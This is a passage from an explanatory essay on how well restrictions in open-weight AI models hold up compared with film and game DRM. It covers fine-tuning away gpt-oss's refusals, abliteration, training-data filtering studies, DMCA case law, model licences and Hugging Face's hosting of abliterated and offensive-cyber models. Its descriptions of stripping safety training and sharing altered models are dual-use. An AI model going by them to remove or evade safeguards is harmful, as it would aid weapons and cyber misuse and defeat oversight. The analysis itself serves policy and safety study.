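
OpenAI tried a fuller version of this attack before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing an open-weight model should include changes a malicious user could feasibly make to it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues made such changes to the larger model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a similar model from scratch.

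They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to answer biology questions with a web browser, using public datasets and others that OpenAI had built with experts. The released model had scored zero on one test of written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered model beat OpenAI's baseline for human experts on that test, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

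OpenAI concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had also placed under that level. Other open-weight models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the tests. These comparisons date from 2025, and models released since are much more capable.

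OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues also found that this halving made no substantial difference. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities, for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. After they removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, the two models scored about equally on biology.

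This is poor evidence against filtering as O'Brien and colleagues practised it. A fact that appears in a hundred papers will still appear in about fifty after a developer removes half of them, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter was designed to remove every relevant document. Wallace and colleagues concluded that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they did not try this, and they acknowledged elsewhere that putting the removed documents back might improve the model further. Most of the altered model's gains in biology came from losing its refusals and from the browser, which can supply missing facts.

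### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines or treat patients. O'Brien and colleagues treated whatever WMDP tested as unwanted and did not try to decide where the line should be. Their word list removed many harmless documents along with the relevant ones.

Removing less of each document can reduce this damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about indoor farming has one sentence about food poisoning, a token filter can remove that sentence and keep the rest, while a document filter must keep or delete the entire article.

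The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, which overlaps with medicine. They trained a small AI model to label each token in the training data as medical or not, then used the labels when training a new model. In one version of the method, the new model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the new model never saw it.

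In experiments on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering by token reduced biology ability less than filtering by document did, for the same loss of medical ability. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a slowdown: how many times as much training computation a filtered model needs as an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. At the largest model size, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for replacing tokens.

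An attacker does not necessarily need 7,000 times as much computing, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows the language and many related subjects. In Rathi and Radford's attack, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a model that had undergone unlearning to catch up with an unfiltered model. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

Token filtering also can't separate good uses from bad ones when both depend on the same facts. Rathi and Radford suggested that a company could offer the public a filtered model and keep a complete one for trusted users. That suits a company that controls access to its models, but once it publishes the complete model's weights, anyone can use them.

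### Toxicity and other tendencies

Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights trained by another team, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the other, but it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance.

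O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the difference depends on how precise the missing information is. A technical procedure depends on facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work them out, while an insult requires no special facts. Rathi and Radford similarly noted that the words used in toxic text also appear in harmless contexts in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared only one pair of small models.

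Removing harmful text can also make it harder for a model to recognise what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

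The researchers thought the token-filtered model did well because it only had to distinguish familiar subjects from an unfamiliar one. It was worse at telling one medical specialty from another, so a developer probably couldn't teach it to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI filtered the training images for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after it released the first version, whose safety filter users could delete. It used a classifier to score each image for explicit content from 0 to 1 and kept only those that scored below 0.1.

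Many angry users complained that the new model was bad at drawing nudity and human bodies in general, and that it no longer imitated certain artists. The second problem arose because Stability AI had also replaced the part of the model that interprets prompts. But the company acknowledged that its filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training images. The classifier had removed many harmless pictures, much as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed harmless documents.

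Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it made by training the 2.0 model further on images selected with a cut-off of 0.98. That cut-off let through nearly everything except the most explicit pictures. The retraining partly reversed the company's own filter, and any user with enough images and computing power could have done the same. Many users stayed with the 1.x models, which were still available and had been trained on less filtered images, so the filter in 2.0 could not affect them, however durable it was.

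### Stronger suppression and larger models

O'Brien and colleagues tried to do more than leave a subject out. They used an AI model to rewrite biology papers with false information and added the altered papers to the training data, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct. The false papers did not help overall and often raised scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspected that even false papers had made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the test.

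A method from November 2026 worked better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents but used some of them to make the model worse at medicine during pretraining. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the error on the remaining text. After every 50 such steps, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction on the removed documents, which in simplified form is

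θ → θ + *c*η∇*L*(θ),

where *L* is the model's error on medical text, ∇*L* is the gradient of that error, η is the learning rate and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes the error rise.

Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text it took to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. Compared with filtering alone, DETER tripled that amount for a model with 113 million weights and multiplied it by 20 for one with 1 billion. DETER hardly worsened predictions of general text, but the larger model answered biology questions somewhat less well than a model with filtering alone.

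The filtered model with 1 billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the one with DETER needed about 2.1 million. Both amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller and had trained on much less text, so even the unfiltered ones had less medical knowledge to match. A model can also get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, which would help less with answering questions.

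These experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this in models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another team that found it in models with up to 5 billion. But leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights, and Rathi and Radford warned that the trend might reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Filtering is also harder for larger models, because developers need a reliable way to label the data. Rathi and Radford used labels from AI models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company building the most capable model yet has no better model to provide them.

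## Copyright law, licences and hosting platforms

Makers who can't stop people from removing a restriction can still try to make removal illegal, or to have the tools and altered files taken off the websites where people look for them. Film studios have had a strong law for this since 1998. Developers of open-weight models rely mainly on licences, which may be unenforceable, and on the policies of a few hosting companies. In both fields, these rules have affected businesses much more than anonymous individuals.

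### The ban on circumvention

Copying a film without permission was already illegal in most cases when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 of the Act added a general ban on circumventing any technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work (Federal Register, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, 2024).

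Under the Act, circumventing a measure means decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if people ordinarily need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to access the work. DVD encryption fits this definition because a player has to apply a key.

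Section 1201 also bans making and distributing tools for circumvention. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for that purpose. Courts can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit also risks up to five years in prison for a first offence.

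Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. Professors may break a DVD's encryption to copy short clips for their classes, for example, and documentary makers have a similar exemption. But these exemptions don't lift the ban on tools, so nobody may sell a professor a program made for breaking the encryption. For most people the ban on tools matters more, because they could run a program like DeCSS but couldn't write one.

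### Two DVD cases

In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, the studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, for putting DeCSS on its website. The defence argued that DVD encryption was too weak to count as "effective". Judge Kaplan rejected this argument in August 2000, reasoning that the law would then protect only unbreakable locks, which don't need legal protection.

The defence also argued that Linux users needed DeCSS to watch their own discs. The DMCA lets people reverse-engineer a program to make their own software work with it, but Corley had not done so himself, and DeCSS also ran on Windows. Kaplan ordered the defendants to stop posting the program and knowingly linking to sites that offered it. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

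The order did not bind the hundreds of other sites that had copies, and American law did not apply to Jon Johansen in Norway. Norwegian courts acquitted him twice in 2003 because he had bought the DVDs he decrypted.

The second case involved a Missouri business, 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying programs in ordinary shops and said that its customers were making lawful backups. In February 2004 a federal judge in California, Susan Illston, ruled that even if the customers' copying was lawful, the company could not use that as a defence for selling the tool. 321 Studios had also argued that the encryption was no longer effective because its keys were all over the internet. Illston compared this to arguing that a deadbolt isn't a lock because burglars can buy skeleton keys. She ordered the company to stop selling the programs, and it closed that August.

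Free programs that did the same job stayed online, so the law did little to stop people who were willing to look for one. It did, however, keep DVD-copying software from becoming an ordinary retail product with advertising and customer support.

### Takedown notices against LCP tools

EDRLab used the same law to protect its e-book system, LCP, without going to court. In January 2022 it sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the main website for sharing source code, about a version of the DeDRM tools that could unlock LCP books.

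GitHub has a strong reason to act on such notices because, as its *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains, a host that follows the Act's procedure is not liable for copyright infringement by its users. The project's developer, NoDRM, deleted the LCP code and left the rest. NoDRM's *lcpdedrm.py* (2021), which had contained the code, now returns only an error message when someone tries to unlock an LCP book. A note in the file gives the notice as the reason for the removal.

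Someone using the name emtee40 then posted a copy that still had the code. In May 2023, EDRLab (2023) asked GitHub to remove this copy entirely. EDRLab said it could find no other copies on GitHub.

In March 2025, however, commenters whose discussion is collected on Brian Lovin's website pointed to a restored version on another host. One had used it successfully on e-books in EPUB format but not on PDFs, and another reported that it failed on books with the newest encryption. The comments are anonymous, but they agree with what Terence Eden found that month.

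The notices made the tool harder to find and removed it from a project that many readers already used. EDRLab's new encryption profiles probably did more to protect new books, because they made the old tool useless wherever people got it. Together, these measures have been good enough for LCP's customers. EBSCO, a large supplier of e-books to libraries, said it planned to move its own books to LCP in April and May 2026 (EBSCO, 2026).

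### The cost to software that users can modify

The lawyer Wendy Seltzer objected to the ban on circumvention because it affected people who had no interest in piracy. In *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* (2010), she pointed out that companies can get a licence to make players only if the players are "robust" against changes by users. Open source software can't meet this condition, because anyone can change it. A programmer who makes a player without a licence risks a lawsuit under section 1201, even if the player is only for watching discs that people have bought.

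Seltzer compared films with music. CDs had no encryption, so anyone could build a device that played music copied from them. Slim Devices, a small company, made a box that played songs from a computer on a home stereo without needing a record label's permission. Its server software was open source, and users added alarms, radio stations and weather reports. Users also wrote software that let an iPod record sound before this became a commercial feature, but DVD players had nothing comparable.

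Seltzer acknowledged that most people never modify a media player. But they can still benefit when others do, because tinkerers tend to share their improvements and companies copy the best ones.

The comparison doesn't prove that section 1201 caused the difference. Film files were much larger than song files, and computers in 2000 handled music better. Record companies would also say that the same openness helped people share music illegally. But Seltzer's legal point doesn't depend on the comparison. The law burdens players that users can modify, even when those players have nothing to do with copying, but doesn't burden closed players from large manufacturers.

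### What model licences forbid

Model developers attach licences that restrict what people do with a model after downloading it. Meta's Llama licence lets most people use and change the models for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Its acceptable use policy forbids using Llama for purposes such as violence, weapons development, fraud and child exploitation. Recent versions also forbid removing the model's safety measures, so somebody who abliterates a model covered by them breaks the licence even if they never ask it a harmful question.

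Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 2 forbids using the model to harass people or to spread false information intended to harm others. Other developers impose far fewer restrictions. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that allows almost any change, so altering the model's refusals does not in itself break the licence.

Developers have presented these terms to governments as a safeguard. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models in areas such as health care and housing, Meta cited Llama 2's use policy in its answer.

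### Whether anyone can enforce them

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that courts would enforce terms restricting how people use AI models. A software licence normally works because copyright makes it illegal to copy the program without permission, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. But copyright protects human expression, not functional methods, and a model's weights are numbers that a training process calculates. Henderson and Lemley concluded that weights probably have no copyright, in which case the owner would have nothing to license.

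A developer could instead argue that the user agreed to a contract, but Henderson and Lemley raised two problems with that argument. First, some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy, because federal copyright law overrides state contract law on that subject. Second, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If one person accepts Meta's terms, removes the model's restrictions and posts it, someone who downloads that copy may never have agreed to any terms.

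Henderson and Lemley also noted that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction, although people had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without consent. Developers had only suspended some accounts on their own platforms. Henderson and Lemley thought that companies of this size could afford lawyers, and took the lack of lawsuits as a sign that the legal case was weak. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because many of the people who make such images are anonymous or have no money, so suing them would achieve little even under a perfect licence.

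In 1996 an American appeals court enforced a licence on data that it assumed had no copyright. ProCD had sold a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM, with a licence that limited buyers to non-commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg had bought a copy and put the listings on a website. The court reasoned that copyright restricts everybody, while a contract restricts only those who accept it, so such a contract doesn't amount to a private copyright. A company that clicks "accept" to download Llama is in much the same position as Zeidenberg.

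Other courts have been less willing to accept this. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim against Google by the lyrics website Genius, which did not own the copyright in the lyrics. Whether a model licence can be enforced may therefore depend on where the developer sues. The phone book case also doesn't help developers against people who got the model from someone else. Even on the view most favourable to developers, licences mainly bind companies that download from the official source and have something to lose.

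Henderson and Lemley saw some good in this, because broad terms can discourage honest research and keep competitors out. They preferred to let legislators decide which uses of AI to ban.

### Whether removing refusals is circumvention

Section 1201 would protect developers more strongly than a contract, because it applies to everyone and also bans circumvention tools. If a model's refusals counted as a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, abliterating the model might be illegal, and so might publishing a program that does it.

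In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a request from researchers who test AI systems for bias and harmful answers. They wanted an exemption from section 1201 because they feared their methods might break the law. The Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of this kind of research. Opponents included the organisation that licenses DVD encryption, which worried that the exemption might extend to disc players with AI features.

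The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against the exemption, mainly because the researchers did not seem to need it. It divided AI systems' safeguards into external filters, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and training. None of these requires a user to supply a key or anything similar for access. Almost any prompt will produce an answer, and a cleverly worded one is processed like any other. The Office therefore found that such prompts probably do not legally count as circumvention.

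The Office considered safety training "unlikely to be an effective control", partly for the same reason and partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident. It cited the 2023 experiments by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues for this.

The argument from accidental damage is weaker than the argument about access, because Kaplan and Illston had both refused to disregard a protection measure just because it was flimsy. The access argument applies even more clearly to a downloaded model. The user has the complete weights and can run them before changing anything, so the refusals limit which answers the user gets but don't prevent access to the model.

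The decision is still limited. The Office considered only systems that people use online, where companies can suspend accounts, and it called the evidence about which copyrighted works were involved thin. It did not decide whether copyright protects models at all, or rule on any particular person's conduct, which would be up to a court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reported that the Librarian adopted the recommendation in full. Suzy Wilson, one of the Office's lawyers, told IPWatchdog that this was no judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

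The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the Office's explanation "actually good news" because it said that common research methods do not by themselves break the law. The Office also invited researchers to seek the exemption again if they found evidence that section 1201 was hindering their work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists ten proposed classes of exemption for the next round, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026.

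Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act may protect encrypted weights. A customer with an encrypted copy of Gemini can't use the model until the hardware has obtained a key with the developer's approval, which is very close to the Act's definition of access control. If copyright covers weights, extracting them from the machine could be circumvention, and selling a device to extract them could also be illegal. Section 1201 would then help developers who already use locked hardware, but not those who publish their weights.

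### Hosting platforms

A developer who can't win in court may still get help from the website that hosts the altered model. Hugging Face matters most because many people look for models there. Large models can also take up hundreds of gigabytes, which makes them harder to distribute widely than a small program like DeCSS.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026, but it does not ban altered models as such. A model without refusals may do all of these things, but its maker can say it was not designed to. Weidmann, whose program removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine."

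ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* describes another rule that could apply more widely. Before uploading anything that could be misused to create child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. Removing a model's refusals increases it, so a strict reading might cover many abliterated models. These models remain on the platform, which suggests that Hugging Face does not read the rule this way. The policy was also written with other problems in mind, since Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presented consent as its central idea, and consent is more useful for deciding about fake pictures of real people than about hacking tools.

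In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down the GLM-5.3 version with "offensive cyber" in its name but left up the maker's other models. These included another GLM-5.3 model, which users could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another leading Chinese model. Models from other makers also stayed up, even though they were openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware and programs that record what people type. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

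Judging a model by its advertising is common. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists a project's marketing and documentation among the factors GitHub considers, and section 1201 likewise makes marketing one of its tests for a tool. This works fairly well for a shop that sells DVD copiers, since a product is hard to sell when the seller can't mention its purpose, but it works badly for abliterated models. Their users already know what "abliterated" means, so a maker can drop "offensive" from the name and upload the same weights.

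A stricter policy at one company would also move some models elsewhere. In May 2025 the image-model website Civitai announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Its users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the collection there. When Transformer asked about similar models that December for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Hugging Face spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its rules and asked people to report it. The prolific uploaders the reporters had identified still had their accounts.

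The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward nevertheless thought Hugging Face could do more. Determined criminals can strip a model themselves, he told Stokel-Walker, but that is different from offering stripped models to everyone. In practice, the 321 Studios case depended on the same distinction. Removing altered models from the most popular website wouldn't stop a professional team, but it would make casual users search harder and trust a less familiar source. It would also inconvenience security researchers who use the models for legitimate tests.

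### Duties of people who alter models

European law puts duties on people who alter AI models, but few of those duties apply to someone who removes a model's refusals. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open source releases. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who changes a model and releases the result can also become a provider, with duties that cover the change.

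Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company or person who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified version, as a rule of thumb, if the change uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Meta reported about 6.4 million GPU hours for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, so a third would be over 2 million. Removing that model's refusals took half an hour on one GPU in the *Badllama 3* experiments, and abliteration needs no training. A company that spends months training a model on Finnish law could therefore come closer to the threshold than someone who removes its refusals to explain nerve agents.

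The Act has other rules for businesses that build products on an altered model. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must generally make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, whoever trained the model. People who run a model at home for private purposes have almost no duties under the Act.

American federal law imposes no general duty to preserve a model's refusals, but it punishes some uses of a model, such as fraud or making sexual images of children. States can do the same. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies under California's unfair competition law, alleging that they had used altered open models to make fake sexual images of real people. None of the models' developers had brought such a case.

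California's AI Transparency Act requires people to leave a safeguard in place. It covers widely used systems that make images, video or sound, which must put a hidden label in their output. As Henderson and Lemley explain, the developer must require anyone who licenses the system to keep this labelling working. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Revoking a licence can't delete a downloaded file, but the duty to stop comes from the Act itself, so it doesn't depend entirely on whether copyright protects the weights. An amendment passed in 2025 also bars hosting platforms, starting in January 2027, from knowingly offering systems that leave out the required labels.

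## How far the argument about software applies to weights

The software cases suggest a general argument about any program or model that its maker releases with a content restriction. It has five premises:

1. Users hold everything they need to run it.
2. Users can change it.
3. Someone can separate the restriction from the part people want.
4. One altered copy can serve everyone.
5. The maker cannot recall copies.

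If all five are true, the restriction lasts until one capable person removes it and shares the result. After that, it binds only people who don't know about the altered copy or don't bother to get it. All five were true of xpdf. Restrictions that lasted longer made one of the five false or hard to meet. TiVo users could not run the code they had changed, and Denuvo makes its checks hard to separate from the game.

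Most of the argument applies to open-weight models. It is weakest on separability, because a developer can leave an ability out of a model altogether. It also does not cover time, which matters differently for a model than for a film or a game.

### Running and changing a model

An ordinary open-weight release gives users everything except the hardware. Hardware can be an obstacle, since Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, far too many for a home computer. But people can rent large computers, and using such models is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers'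 advertised prices, and someone running an altered copy on rented machines might pay more.

A developer can try to make the first premise false by withholding something users need to run the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's answers were often offensive. Users could find substitutes for the missing code online. Withholding the key to encrypted weights works better, because nobody can recreate a key from general knowledge.

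Another option is to publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion, and that nobody knows how much harder this gets as the missing portion grows. The user's computer must also contact the server repeatedly while the model generates an answer, which slows the model down.

The second premise is true of both weights and code, but for different reasons. A programmer who wants to remove a check has to find it and understand it. Nobody can read weights this way, but fine-tuning requires only examples of the desired answers. Fine-tuning takes less understanding than editing a program but gives less control, because the user has to test the model to find out what has changed, whereas someone who deletes a line from Okular already knows.

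A developer therefore can't predict what a released model will become. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the full range of models others might make from it. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can delete some of its weights, store them less precisely or merge them with those of another model. Current safeguards typically fail in at least some of the resulting models. The theorem about SpecDef rules out one class of defences, but an attacker can use any of these methods.

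So a model's resistance to clever prompts is also a poor guide to whether its safeguards will survive the release of its weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 against such prompts but noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how robust those safeguards are.

### Separating the restriction from the rest

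The third premise holds for refusals even though they have no line of code to delete. A restriction is separable if some easy change removes it and leaves the rest working, and abliteration does this for refusals.

Data filtering is different because it leaves no separate restriction to remove. A model that never learned a subject resembles a document reader whose makers never wrote a print command. Adding printing to the reader requires a programmer who knows how printing works, whereas a user with suitable texts and computing time can teach the model the subject without understanding it, because training can add an ability just as it can remove a refusal. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, adding the missing knowledge took far more training than removing refusals does. Filtering is therefore more durable than trained refusals, but less permanent than leaving a feature out of a program.

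A model can also use documents it has never seen, which a program with a missing feature cannot do. It is unclear how much this weakens filtering. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, so a model that knows a subject may also use a search tool better than one that doesn't. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models on complex tasks.

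For some subjects, a developer can't leave out the dangerous part. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking, where attack and defence are closely linked. A model that can find flaws to repair can usually also find flaws to exploit, so the developer has to rely on refusals or on filters outside the model.

### Sharing the cost of removal

In 2023 Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on removing the refusals from the largest Llama 2 model. They kept the result to themselves, but suppose someone else had shared it with 10,000 people. The cost per person would have been

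$200 ÷ 10,000 = $0.02.

Newer models can cost more to alter. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, or 12 cents each when split among the same 10,000 people. Even a defence that made the $200 job a thousand times as expensive would raise each person's share only to $20.

Tamper resistance therefore can't make altered models too expensive for users, so it has to deter the people who would make and share the first copy. A cost of $1,200 probably won't deter them, but $200,000 might for a while, because it would deter hobbyists, and a government or criminal gang that could afford it might prefer to keep the altered model secret.

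The same reasoning applies to knowledge that a developer filtered out. One person can retrain the model and publish it, so filtering makes only the first copy harder to produce. Obstacles that every user faces last longer because one person can't remove them for everyone else. Each user of an altered model still has to find it, trust a stranger's file and pay for computing, just as each player who uses a Denuvo bypass has to take the security risk.

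Models fit the fourth premise even better than films do. On Biddle and colleagues' darknet, someone had to copy each film separately, but one altered model can answer any number of requests, including ones its maker never thought of. In this respect it is more like DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs, than a film.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Supporters of open weights accept the fifth premise. In July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter opposing restrictions on open models. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

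Permanence is also one of the main reasons people want open weights. AISI lists among their benefits a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw. Vonk, who regularly recommends running models at home, says that nobody can take away a model on your own machine, and that criminals can keep theirs for the same reason.

Being unable to recall a model matters more when its effects are hard to predict. Shevlane notes that the harm a technology does can depend on later developments, such as complementary technologies. A developer might correctly judge a model safe when releasing it, but the model might no longer be safe a year later, after someone has built better tools for using it.

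### What a delay is worth

Denuvo's copy protection could be worth its price even though crackers eventually beat it, because games earn much of their money in the first few weeks. The risk from an altered model doesn't fall on a similar schedule, because it depends partly on what other models are available. The model remains as useful to a criminal as it was at release until better models with equally weak restrictions appear, after which it adds little risk.

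Delay helps if defenders use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected partners. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported on GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download. In their test on known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded almost as often as Mythos Preview, completing 50 attacks to Mythos Preview's 56, according to Vonk.

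Anthropic's restrictions lost value without anyone having to break them when another developer published a model with similar abilities. DRM has no equivalent, because releasing one film doesn't unlock another. How long a restriction on an AI model stays effective therefore depends partly on what competitors do, however well its maker protects it. AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models it tested in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, the only subject the estimate covers, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025.

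Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a mathematical model. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and each group of people has a constant chance per year, λ, of getting an adequate substitute by theft, by imitation or from a competitor. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to that group, publishing it immediately would increase what the group can be expected to have at that date by

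*q* × e^(−λ*t*).

Commey assumes a baseline λ of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who have fewer ways to get a substitute. After one year, release would have added 39 percent of the model's value for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. For casual criminals, who have almost no chance of getting a substitute, it would have added nearly 100 percent. Withholding a model can thus hold back defenders more than it holds back the most capable attackers, while protecting people mainly from the least capable attackers.

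These rates are assumptions, not measurements, and Commey found that each of the four release policies compared could be best under some assumptions. The model also treats the groups' chances as independent, but in practice a release like GLM-5.3 gives everyone a substitute on the same day.

Removable safeguards have some value in Commey's model, which assumes that they deter some casual misuse, although sophisticated attackers strip them and honest users face some inconvenience. This is reasonable, but how much misuse they deter depends on how easily people can find an altered copy. Hugging Face has thousands of altered copies, so the safeguards may deter little casual misuse.

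### Keeping the weights on a server

Most of the argument doesn't apply to a developer who never gives users the weights. Shevlane calls this structured access. Model weights are information that people can copy and inspect, and also a tool that people can use. Publishing the weights provides both, while running the model on a server lets people use the tool without having the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

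Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. OpenAI allowed some uses of its early model GPT-3, such as picking out keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane thought both sets of controls were possible for software on a user's own computer but called this "an uphill struggle".

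Developers have reason to keep a model on a server because they can't publish only the harmless part of what it contains. In Shevlane's words, "there exists no sweet spot" at which users know enough for good purposes only. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it first published only smaller versions, which were less able to write convincing fake news but also worse at everything else. With a server, the developer can watch how people use the full model, change the rules, block particular users or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

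In exchange, users lose the ability to modify the model freely, run it offline or keep their questions from the provider, and they depend on the provider's judgement about what to allow. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2. The letter also reports that two leading closed models had refused security requests from the letter writer's own team. These are anecdotes, but they show a drawback of closed models that tests of harmful requests don't measure.

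Shevlane suggested ways to recover some of what users lose. A provider could let customers fine-tune a model under supervision, and researchers could send in a program that analyses the weights and get back only the results. An independent organisation could host models for universities that can't afford their own servers. Qi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that fine-tuning is hard to supervise. Customers can also still imitate a hosted model through distillation.

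Shevlane also answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. Publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. The least powerful people also don't necessarily benefit most from a freely available technology, since an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. Governments or independent bodies, rather than the companies, could decide who gets access. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on institutions that did not exist when Shevlane wrote.

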